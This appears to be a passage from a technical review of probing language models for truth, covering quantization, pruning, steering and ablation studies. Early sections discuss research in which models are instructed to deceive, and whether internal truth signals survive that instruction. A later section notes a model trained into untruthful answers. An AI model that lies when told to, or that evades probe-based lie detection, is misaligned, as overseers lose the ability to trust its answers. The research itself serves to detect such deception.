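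Here $\bar f_d$ and $\bar f_t$ are the lists of averages under the deceptive and truthful instructions, and $A_d$ and $A_t$ are the sets of features active under each. $D$ is the distance between the two lists. $C$, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. $O$ is the share of active features that the two conditions have in common.

A neutral instruction and a truthful one produced similar activity, with $C$ above 0.95 and $O$ above 0.80 at every layer. In LLaMA3.1-8B, the deceptive instruction made both measures drop sharply between layers 10 and 16, while the distance $D$ rose to a peak. A probe can therefore still predict the answer well even though the activity it reads has changed considerably.

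It is less clear that this change involved the truth signal, because each average combines true and false statements. If half of the statements are true, a feature that is active for true statements under one instruction and for false statements under the other would have the same average in both conditions. All three measures would therefore miss a complete reversal of the truth signal. The shift they did detect may reflect the instruction to deceive rather than a change in how the model represents facts.

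The researchers' other results don't fit well with their suggestion that the lie arises late, in the choice of words. The sharpest changes in LLaMA3.1-8B came between layers 10 and 16, and on simple statements the probes were most accurate around layer 14. Much of the change therefore happened before or around the layer where the signal was easiest to read. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each instruction. If a model always lies when told to, a statement is false exactly when the model is about to answer "True", so a probe trained under that instruction could be detecting either the statement's truth or the upcoming answer.

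### Perfect scores can hide a weaker signal

When a probe's accuracy is already near 100%, a large change in the signal might not show in its score, which is called a ceiling effect. Suppose a model's activity along the probe's direction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of $+m$ for true statements and $-m$ for false ones. A probe with its threshold at zero is right with probability $\Phi(m)$, the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $m$.

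*Quantized but Deceptive?* also uses a separability ratio, which does not have this ceiling. The ratio is the variance between the true and false groups divided by the variance within them. In this example it equals $m^2$.

| Signal strength ($m$) | Separability ratio | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 99.99997% |
| 3 | 9 | 99.87% |
| 2 | 4 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 84.1% |

When the signal weakens from 5 to 3, the ratio falls by almost two-thirds, but the probe's accuracy falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. Few test sets could detect such a small change. Even if a probe makes no mistakes on 500 statements, its true error rate could be as high as 0.6%, which corresponds to a signal of 2.5.

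In the paper, the separability ratio was lower under the deceptive prompts than under an honest one, while probe accuracy was nearly identical. The ratio was also lower in the quantized versions of the model than in the original. So both instructions to lie and compression changed something inside the models. But the ratio is an average over all the dimensions of the model's activity, and a probe may rely on a few that hardly changed. A lower ratio therefore does not prove that the signal in the probe's direction became weaker.

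When a probe's accuracy isn't already near its ceiling, it sometimes falls under a deceptive instruction. An appendix to *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* lists scores for a type of probe designed to handle negated statements. From layer 16 of LLaMA3.1-8B onwards, this probe was three to seven percentage points less accurate under the deceptive instruction than under the truthful one. In the last layer of Gemma2-9B, it scored 75% under the deceptive instruction and 86% under the truthful one. The paper's claim that the factual signal survives is still reasonable, but the signal was harder to read under the deceptive instruction.

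Harder test questions are one way to avoid the ceiling. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) probed three 4-bit models on four sets of questions. On simple statements about topics such as capitals and chemical symbols, linear probes ranked a true answer above a false one at least 99.8% of the time. On TruthfulQA, where the false answers resemble mistakes people make, they did so 90% to 92% of the time, so a loss of signal would be easier to see there. But because all three models were compressed, even these scores do not show how much of the signal compression had removed. The test sets also had only about 80 items each, so a measured accuracy of 80% could be wrong by about nine points in either direction.

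Fu, Li and colleagues found in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* that pruning, which removes weights from a model to make it smaller, also disrupts the internal features that probes use to detect false statements.

### A model with one signal and one gain

Suppose next that a probe really is perfect before and after some damage, with no hidden drop in accuracy. A very simple model shows why this still does not locate the fault. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the model's output be:

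$$y = g\,t + \varepsilon$$

The gain $g$ is how strongly the truth signal affects the output, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model answers "True" if $y$ is above zero, so it is right with probability $\Phi(g/0.5)$. With $g = 1$, its accuracy is 97.7%. If damage reduces $g$ to 0.05, accuracy falls to 54.0%, barely better than guessing. A probe that reads $t$ is right every time in both cases.

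The equation doesn't specify whether the gain is applied before or after the layer where the probe reads. If a later layer applies it, the fault is downstream of the probe. But the equation also describes a model in which an early layer writes $g\,t$ into the residual stream, the probe reads it there, and the noise enters later. In that model, the damage changes the values the probe reads from +1 and −1 to +0.05 and −0.05. The probe only needs to tell positive from negative, so it still makes no mistakes. Even if the probed layer had a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the probe would almost never be wrong. The later layers work exactly as they did before, but the signal that reaches them is now too faint to overcome the noise, so the fault is upstream of the probe.

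As with covert face recognition, one measure survives because it needs much less of the signal than the other.

Damage can also redirect a signal without weakening it. Suppose that an early layer writes the signal along a direction $v$ and later layers read it along a direction $u$, both of length 1. The gain is then:

$$g = u \cdot v = \cos\theta$$

In the undamaged model, the two directions match and $g$ is 1. If damage turns $v$ by 87 degrees, $g$ falls to about 0.05. A researcher who trains a new probe on the damaged model will find the signal at full strength in its new direction, and the probe will again be perfect. But the later layers are not retrained, so they still read the old direction.

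A researcher could detect both kinds of damage by reusing the healthy model's probe and recording the size of its output as well as its sign. In both cases the output would shrink to about a twentieth of its original size. An output that did not shrink would be better evidence that this particular signal had survived intact.

Finding that a probe can still read the truth signal when answers fail would not prove that the fault is downstream of the signal. An answer depends on more than the truth of the statement. The model also has to represent that the prompt asks for "True" or "False", for example, and damage to an early layer might have spoiled that representation instead. The model might also hold two copies of the truth signal, and damage could ruin the copy that later layers use while the probe reads the other.

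### What follows from an unchanged probe

If a probe still separates true statements from false ones at layer 16 while the model's answers fail, the model has not lost all trace of the difference before that layer, at least for statements like those in the test. This rules out any explanation of the bad answers that requires such a loss.

The failure is also repairable in principle, because the probe calculates the right verdict from the activity at that layer. In the example with the faint signal, multiplying the signal by 20 before the noise enters would restore the model's original accuracy.

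To find the fault, researchers have to intervene. They can use activation patching to copy all the activity at the probed layer of the healthy model into the damaged one, and vice versa. The table shows the accuracy the simple model would have after each kind of patching. In the last row, the parts before and after the probed layer each reduce the signal to 22% of its strength, for a combined gain of 0.05.

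| Where the gain was lost | Healthy activity in damaged model | Damaged activity in healthy model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the probed layer | 97.7% | 54.0% |
| After the probed layer | 54.0% | 97.7% |
| Equally before and after | 67.3% | 67.3% |

The probe scores 100% in all three rows, but patching gives a different result in each.

### Patching compressed models

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the first of these tests to 4-bit and 2-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which they made with GPTQ. They gave both versions facts to complete. The 4-bit version lost some accuracy, while the 2-bit version got nothing right and tended to produce common words such as "the".

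They tracked the correct answer through the layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activity at an earlier layer. They focused on facts that the original model completed correctly and the 4-bit version did not. In the 4-bit version, the correct answer still gained probability in the middle and later layers, but less than in the original, and another word ended up more probable.

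Zhou and colleagues took the original model's early-layer activity at the last token of the fact's subject and inserted it into the 4-bit version. The probability of the correct answer rose substantially, so the rest of the compressed model could still use a good signal. Much of the fault therefore lay in the early layers, where the model first retrieves information about the subject. Finding the correct answer readable in some layers was not enough to place the fault in the layers after them. Compression had altered the later layers too, so they may also have contributed to the errors.

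In the 2-bit version, the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability near zero at every layer, and the same treatment, inserting healthy activity at the subject, did not help. More than 30% of the signals that switch neurons on or off had the wrong sign, and the neurons' contributions bore almost no resemblance to those in the original model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the knowledge signal never forms in this version and that the later layers could not have used it anyway. The logit lens detects only information that is already in the form the output step uses, so a trained probe might have found some trace that it missed. Still, these results are good evidence against assuming that a model with collapsed answers must still encode the truth.

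These results do not show what happened to the 2x8 model, which also uses 2 bits per weight. It still judged 81% of "and" statements correctly and scored 55% on MMLU, so its collapse was much less complete. It also had further training after compression. To find out whether it kept a truth signal, researchers would have to probe it, preferably with hard questions and a probe trained on the original model. If the signal was there, they could patch activity between it and the original to find where the answers went wrong.

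## What a truth probe is reading

If researchers probed the collapsed 2x8 model and could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly, that would show that some signal had survived the damage. To call it a signal of truth, they would still have to rule out other properties that usually accompany truth, such as how familiar a statement is or how strongly its words are associated.

### When probes beat answers

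By 2023 several groups had found that probes could judge facts slightly more accurately than the models' own answers, and some researchers compared the gap to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined the disagreements between probes and answers more closely in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments for GPT-J.

| Questions | Model's answers | Linear probe | Both combined |
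|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes–no questions from web searches) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

CREAK was the only dataset with many questions on which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors there. On the other datasets, the model was often confident while the probe was unsure, or each did better on different questions. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

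The last column shows that combining the model's answers with the probe beat the probe alone in four of six tests, so the answers must have contained some information that the probe missed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the answers are a degraded copy of what the probe reads, since such a copy would add nothing to the original.

The probe also had an unfair advantage because it was trained on many labelled examples, while the model was given none. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe of the original model on SciQ and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on BoolQ.

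The same problem affects *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, October 2026), which studied what a user's request requires rather than whether a statement is true. Its probes predicted whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world, as a booking does. In four models, the probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. Given four labelled examples and asked for the labels in words, the same models were right for only 54% to 69%.

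But word-counting classifiers that saw only the text of the requests, not the models' activity, scored 83% to 86%. They also beat the models' verbal answers, so a probe's advantage over those answers does not by itself show that a model has knowledge it cannot express. Much of the gap probably comes from the 1,600 labelled examples used to train the probes and the text classifiers. From these examples, they learned the researchers' conventions, such as counting "find a hotel" as a request for information even if the user means to book.

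The probes picked up something beyond wording. On 220 requests with misleading words, they scored 58% to 62%, while the text classifiers scored 36% to 39%.

### False answers that the model recalls

LLaMA-3-8B might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago are often mentioned together. It might also name the wrong city for someone it has no information about. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the model produces these two false answers in different ways.

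The researchers gave the model 12,293 facts to complete, and it got 3,506 right. To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. There were 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

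The researchers then intervened layer by layer, either corrupting the activity at the subject's name, blocking attention from the name to the last token, or corrupting the activity at the last token. Correct answers and associated errors depended on nearly the same parts of the model at the same depths. Unassociated errors depended much less on the subject.

Some of this similarity is built in, because the researchers had used blocked attention to sort the errors. They acknowledge this and treat the other two interventions as an independent check. But the check is only partly independent, because if an answer depends heavily on information from a name, corrupting the activity at that name should change the answer too.

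The attempts to detect errors are better evidence. A probe at the last token had a ranking score of 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.69 for associated ones (guessing gives 0.5). Four other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on associated errors.

The sorting helps the researchers here because it matches the associated errors to correct answers in how much they rely on the subject. A probe that detects truth should lose little of its advantage over guessing after this matching, while one that detects recall should lose almost all of it. The actual probe lost more than half. The remaining advantage could come from a weak signal of truth or from some other clue.

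Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% for questions it had answered correctly.

A probe that detected only recall could easily pass for a truth probe. Suppose it always separates recalled answers from guesses but cannot tell a correct answer from an associated error. About 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors were associated, so on a representative mixture its ranking score would be:

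$$0.84 \times 1 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.92$$

Suppose that damage makes the model recall "Chicago" where it used to recall "Honolulu". The probe's reading stays the same, because the model is still recalling something about Obama, but the answer is now false. A researcher who took the reading as a measure of truth would conclude that the truth signal was intact and look for a fault downstream, when the fault was in the recall itself.

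Tests with ready-made statements have a similar weakness. "The city of Paris is in France" pairs two names that belong together, and most false versions do not. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements like this one. The probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had ranking scores near 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. We would expect this if they were detecting whether the city and country belonged together and missing the "not".

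From the middle layers onwards, the same kind of probe handled both types of statement, so it was reading something closer to truth there. But probes trained on simple statements did badly on claims that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on the counting claims scored 0.82, so the information was present in a different form.

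### How rewording weakens the signal

A statement stays true when someone misspells it or puts its words in an odd order. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could still separate true statements from false ones after changes like these. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged statements into Yoda's word order, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. Because they trained new probes on each altered version, a lower score means that true and false statements had become harder to separate inside the model, not that an old probe no longer fitted.

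The paper used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered text was to the model. On the original statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had ranking scores from 0.75 to 0.98, depending on the set of questions. The scores fell on every set as the text became less familiar. The paper summarizes each decline as a slope, where 0 means unfamiliar wording made no difference.

| Model and statements | Measure | Slope |
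|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple statements | Linear probe | −0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple statements | Non-linear probe | −0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple statements | Model's own judgment | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | Non-linear probe | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenBookQA | Non-linear probe | −0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Non-linear probe | −1.76 |

The slopes also varied widely between models, from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. They are best used for rough comparisons, because the paper reports a slope of −1.76 for MMLU in one analysis and −0.53 in another that used the same model and type of probe.

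Haller and colleagues may go too far in concluding that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing. A person who cannot decipher a badly misspelled sentence cannot judge whether it is true, but may still know the fact. Unfamiliarity also does not explain everything, since translation made the signal much harder to read without making the text measurably less familiar. Negation did not make the signal much harder to read or the text measurably less familiar. This does not contradict Poulis and colleagues, who tested existing probes on negated statements instead of training new ones.

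In the 8B model, the ranking scores of the model's own judgments fell faster than those of the probes, although both started at 0.96 or higher. Odd wording can therefore create a gap between a probe's scores and those of the model's answers, even when nothing in the model is damaged.

### One model, four sets of questions

In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes on four models had ranking scores of 0.80 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions, while three methods based on the models' output scored 0.44 to 0.64. One of these methods, P(True), uses the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The other two measure how uncertain the model is about its next token and how much its answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times.

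The researchers then tested Qwen2-7B on three more ordinary sets of questions. This time they compared P(True) with a simple classifier that checks whether the model's internal activity is closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones.

| Ranking score | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Internal activity | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

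The gap nearly disappears on the ordinary questions, and P(True) does slightly better on CommonsenseQA. This comparison covers only one model and one output-based method. The size of the TruthfulQA gap is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the same model's P(True) score as 0.64, though that would still leave a wide gap.

The model is the same in every column, so the dissociation depends on the questions and cannot be a general separation between the model's internal signals and its answers. TruthfulQA selects questions that tend to elicit confident wrong answers, much as neuropsychologists publish the cases that catch their attention. Still, a failure limited to one kind of question can be a real fact about a system. KT's reading problem, for example, needed an explanation even though it was limited to irregular words.

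One possible explanation is that the probe learned from its labelled examples what TruthfulQA's misconceptions look like. The poor transfer between sets of questions supports this, since a probe that detected truth in general should have done much better. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other three sets, depending on the model. On a fifth set, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, worse than guessing, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99.

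Two other results suggest there is also a more general signal. A method that finds a direction without correctness labels scored 0.80 and 0.85 on TruthfulQA in the two larger models, well above the output-based methods. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on several sets of questions and tested it on one they had left out, average scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. These models probably have a fairly general signal of correctness, but a probe trained on a single set of questions may pick up something narrower.

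### Readable information and used information

A model might not use even a general truth signal to produce its answers. In Jonas and Kording's chip, the transistors that tracked the brightness of a pixel did not set the brightness of the next pixel. Two papers raised this concern about language models in 2021. Ravichander and colleagues asked whether a probe's accuracy shows that information matters for a task, and Elazar and colleagues proposed "amnesic probing", in which researchers remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Citing both papers, Liu and colleagues warn that a probe's success or failure does not show whether a model uses a feature.

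Cho and colleagues removed the correctness signal from the activity of five models, and a classifier's ranking score dropped to between 0.48 and 0.51. They call the signal "necessary", but they showed only that it was necessary for their classifier. They did not let the models continue from the altered activity to see whether the answers got worse.

Another test is steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activity and check whether its answers change. The probe's direction may be a poor choice for this. Suppose one part of the activity equals $t + n$, where $t$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $n$ is noise, perhaps from the statement's topic. A second part equals $n$ alone. The best probe subtracts the second part from the first, which leaves $t$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$.

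The average activity for true and false statements differs only in the first part, so the mean difference points along $(1, 0)$. If the model's answer depends only on the first part, a push along the probe's direction moves the answer only 71% as far as a push of the same length along the mean difference, because some of the push changes the second part instead.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between these two extremes in three models:

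$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma$ describes how the activity varies among items with the same label, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction corrects for that variation, as the subtraction did in the example. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches that of the mean difference.

On TruthfulQA, steering with the best probe's direction raised the true answer's score relative to the best false one by only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference did. The two were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. Yet the mean difference was a much worse probe. Its ranking scores for truthfulness and for whether a review was positive were 0.60 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best probes. A model may therefore use a truth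 signal even if steering with a probe's direction does little.

Choosing a different direction does not always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction for correctness, including the mean difference, in models that pass their activity through the same layers repeatedly. The outputs changed, but none of the seven consistently improved the models' success on new questions.

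*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports another failure, in a model that, after training, gave no truthful answers in one type of conversation. A probe could still read the truth perfectly, but small pushes along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each strength. Since the rate of truthful answers was already zero, the experiment could detect only an increase, and larger pushes might have worked.

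### The case for truth directions

The best evidence that some probes read more than wording comes from statements whose wording doesn't indicate whether they are true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) revisits a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions that separate true statements from false ones in two Llama-2 models. Classifiers given only the words were close to chance on most of the same sets of statements. In one test, Marks and Tegmark had trained probes on plain and negated statements about cities and tested them on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes were right 96% and 99% of the time, while the word-based classifier was right 50% of the time.

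The probes did not always transfer so well. When trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, they were right only 7% of the time in the smaller model and 55% in the larger model.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a plausible explanation for why a model would develop a truth direction, based on the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. They trained small networks on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "Churchill, British, France, Paris". Both attributes were usually correct, but in a small share of sequences both were random. A network that detects that the first attribute is wrong can predict the second one better by giving the correct answer a lower probability than it otherwise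 would.

If both attributes are correct with probability $\rho$, and there are very many possible attributes, noticing this saves the network on average:

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is 1 bit per sequence when half of the sequences are correct. When 99% are correct, as in their main experiment, it is only 0.08 bits, but the network still learned to separate true from false. It memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth direction appeared after about 7,500.

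The mechanism is easiest to see in their simplest network. It retrieves the correct attribute for the first subject and subtracts the attribute it was given. The two cancel if they match; otherwise both remain and make the network's internal vector longer. The network then rescales the vector to a fixed length, which shrinks everything else in it, including the prediction for the second subject.

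Suppose the rest of the vector has length 2 and the recalled and given attributes each add a component of length 1, with all three at right angles to one another. The total length is then $\sqrt{4+1+1} \approx 2.45$, so after rescaling the rest has only 82% of the strength it would have after a match. The network becomes less confident in what it recalls, and a boundary now separates its activity after true statements from its activity after false ones.

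The evidence that real text has this structure is weak. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record how the text presents an event, so an article that correctly reports that two things didn't happen would count as containing two falsehoods.

The evidence from a real model is better. Ravfogel and colleagues asked LLaMA3-8B to complete sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer was 4.55 times less likely when the preceding sentences were false than when they were true. They then added the mean difference between true and false statements to the activity at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

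Cho and colleagues also found that steering changed whole answers. Without steering, Qwen2-7B got 56% of TruthfulQA questions wrong. Steering towards correctness reduced this to 52%, and steering the other way raised it to 61%. Random directions made almost no difference. Across six models, the difference between steering one way and the other was 2.8 to 10 percentage points. The direction therefore affects answers, but most errors remained.

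The account from the small networks suggests why. In those networks, "truth" means agreement with the attribute seen most often in training, and the truth direction controls how much the network relies on what it recalls. If this is also true of large models, pushing along that direction should help when the model recalls the right answer but gives it too little weight. It should not help when the model recalls "Chicago", and might even make that answer more likely. None of these studies tested this prediction on associated errors.

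Steering could also help to interpret a probe that stays accurate after damage. Researchers could find a direction that changes the healthy model's answers, then steer the damaged model along it by the same amount. If this no longer changed the answers, the later layers would probably have stopped responding normally to the signal. If it changed them as much as before, the later layers could still use the signal, and the bad answers would more likely have another cause, perhaps a fault in what the model recalls.

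## A few neurons whose loss destroys all output

Compression changes almost every weight in a model slightly, but disabling a few neurons can do much more damage. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models for the neurons whose loss would be most harmful. With three neurons disabled, Qwen2.5-72B answered "What is the capital of France?" with a jumble of Chinese characters and punctuation. The results do not establish the researchers' conclusion that such neurons control core language functions, nor do they show whether the model lost the fact that Paris is the capital.

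### Finding the neurons

The search relied on perplexity, which is calculated from the probability $P$ that the model gives to each token $x_t$ of a text of $T$ tokens, given the tokens before it:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

Qin and colleagues took a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to its token vectors 100 times, and ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed. They set the activity of the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In 12 of the 21 models, this took five neurons or fewer. The table shows perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles for five of the models.

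| Model | Neurons silenced | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.9 | 22,100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.86 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, although the paper links that figure to a model with 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-72B it rose about 2,200-fold, which is still a collapse. Llama-3 models choose among about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged Llama-3.3-70B had a perplexity 30 times higher than that because it gave high probability to the wrong tokens. It answered simple questions with rows of slashes.

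In two small models, the researchers also tested every combination of the four neurons they had found. Silencing any one, two or three of them in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but silencing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

### Scores of zero

Qin and colleagues tested three of the largest models on seven benchmarks, including ones on factual knowledge, science and mathematics. After the ablation, every model scored exactly zero on all seven.

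A model that knew nothing but could still name an option would score about 25% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The damaged models scored zero because they gave no answers that the scoring program could accept. On MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice exam, the program accepted only the exact wording "The answer is", followed by a letter in brackets.

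On two of the other benchmarks, the researchers did not check whether answers were correct, even for the undamaged models. They scored HumanEval, a programming test, by whether the response contained code, and MGSM, a mathematics test, by whether it contained signs of mathematical reasoning. Zeros on these tests show only that the text no longer looked like code or mathematics.

These are floor effects, because once the text has collapsed, factual accuracy measured through text is zero whether or not the model still has the facts. The damaged Qwen2.5-72B's reply to "What is 2 + 2?" did contain a 4, but it also contained "33", and its reply about the language of Brazil contained a 15 and a 6.

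### Why facts are harder to score than fluency

Suppose that a share $q$ of a model's answers is readable, and that a share $k$ of its answers would be right if all of them were readable. If these two things are independent, the measured factual score is:

$$s = qk$$

| Damage | Readable answers ($q$) | Right if readable ($k$) | Measured factual score ($s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 90% |
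| To facts only | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| To fluency only | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| To both | 0% | 10% | 0% |

A double dissociation between fluency and factuality requires one case where only factuality is damaged and another where only fluency is. The first is easy to recognize because the text is still fluent but plainly false. Text can't provide the second, because damage to fluency alone gives the same measurements as damage to both.

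Milder damage helps a little. If 20% of answers are readable and 18% are both readable and right, then 90% of the readable answers are right. But a damaged model may produce readable answers mainly to easy questions, which would make $k$ look too high.

Broca's patient Leborgne could show without speaking that he understood people. Researchers need a similar way to test comprehension in a language model that can no longer write.

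### Testing facts without readable text

Forced choice is the simplest option. The researcher compares the probabilities that the model gives to a few fixed answers and counts the most probable one as its choice, so the model never has to write anything. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting a few individual weights to zero in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its forced-choice accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Since guessing gives about 25%, the model kept nearly three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

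This is close to the missing half of the double dissociation, but forced choice needs a weaker signal than writing an answer, just as choosing between two names is easier than naming a face. Word associations may also be enough to pick the right option in some questions. Forced-choice scores can also fall to the floor, as when the smaller OLMo-1B scored 27.0% after the same treatment. That score does not show that the model had lost its facts, because its choice still depends on the damaged output.

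Answer probabilities give a finer measure. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, "Paris" had a probability of 74% with one critical neuron silenced, 46% with two, and 0.0005% with all three. It then ranked 30,698th among the possible next tokens. This rank is hard to interpret because damage that disrupts all predictions would lower the probability of "Paris" even if the model still connected it with France. A comparison between questions would be more informative:

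$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(\text{Paris}\mid\text{France})}{P(\text{Rome}\mid\text{France})} - \log\frac{P(\text{Paris}\mid\text{Italy})}{P(\text{Rome}\mid\text{Italy})}$$

Here "France" and "Italy" stand for questions about each country's capital. Any general preference for one city's name cancels out. If $\Delta$ stayed clearly above zero across many such pairs, some information about the capitals would still be reaching the output. If $\Delta$ fell to zero, that information might still exist in an earlier layer.

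Restoring the silenced neurons reveals little, because ablation leaves the model's weights unchanged and "Paris" is certain to return. A better test would hold the neurons at one fixed value for every question. If the model then answered "Paris", the neurons must have been supplying something that all the answers needed rather than the fact itself.

Finally, researchers could retrain the damaged model and see whether it learned true facts faster than false ones, as some patients with prosopagnosia relearn correct names faster than wrong ones. Faster learning would suggest that a trace of the facts survived in the weights. But training might replace whatever the missing neurons supplied, so this method could not show that the damaged model was able to use the facts before retraining.

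### Necessary for everything

Qin and colleagues' critical neurons may be like a computer's power supply, which every program needs but which contains no instructions for any of them. Other researchers report ablations that impair language and largely spare reasoning. Ablating these neurons destroyed all output, so the result gives no reason to link them to language in particular.

The researchers' results fit this comparison. They found the same three neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B whether the input was English, French, German, Chinese or Spanish. They also multiplied the critical neurons' activity by different amounts instead of silencing them. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activity raised perplexity from 5.5 to 6.1, reversing its sign raised it to 26, and setting it to zero raised it to 3.85 million. If the neurons carried a detailed message about the text, we would expect reversing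 it to do about as much harm as deleting it. The rest of the model seems to depend more on the activity being large enough than on its sign.

Other research suggests what this activity may do. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) examines "massive activations", values far larger than normal in a few positions of a token's vector. One or two early layers add these values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the model, and late layers cancel them. They appear almost only on the first token and on punctuation and line breaks. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary triggered them when placed first, so the token's meaning hardly matters.

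After the model rescales these vectors, they are nearly identical from one text to another. Many attention heads then use them as an "attention sink", a default place for attention that they do not need elsewhere. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced the sink in Llama-2-7B to a few "super neurons" in an early layer that respond very strongly to the first token. This response occurred even when the text was a string of random tokens.

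*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes four critical neurons in a model that handles images and text, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32, counting from zero. These locations match well with a report by Sun and colleagues that Llama-2-7B, a close relative of that model's language component, creates its massive activations in layer 1 and cancels them in layer 30. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* switched off the relevant positions for only the main sink token in another multimodal model, and scores on all four measures fell to zero.

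*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) did the same to a token chosen at random from those selected by a different criterion, and scores stayed close to normal.

Nobody in these studies directly tested whether silencing Qin and colleagues' neurons removes the massive activations. In their experiments, silencing up to 1,000 of the most active neurons did far less damage than silencing the critical few, which counts against a simple link. But *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* describes a tiny set of neurons, identified by their high activity across many kinds of task, whose removal also made models collapse.

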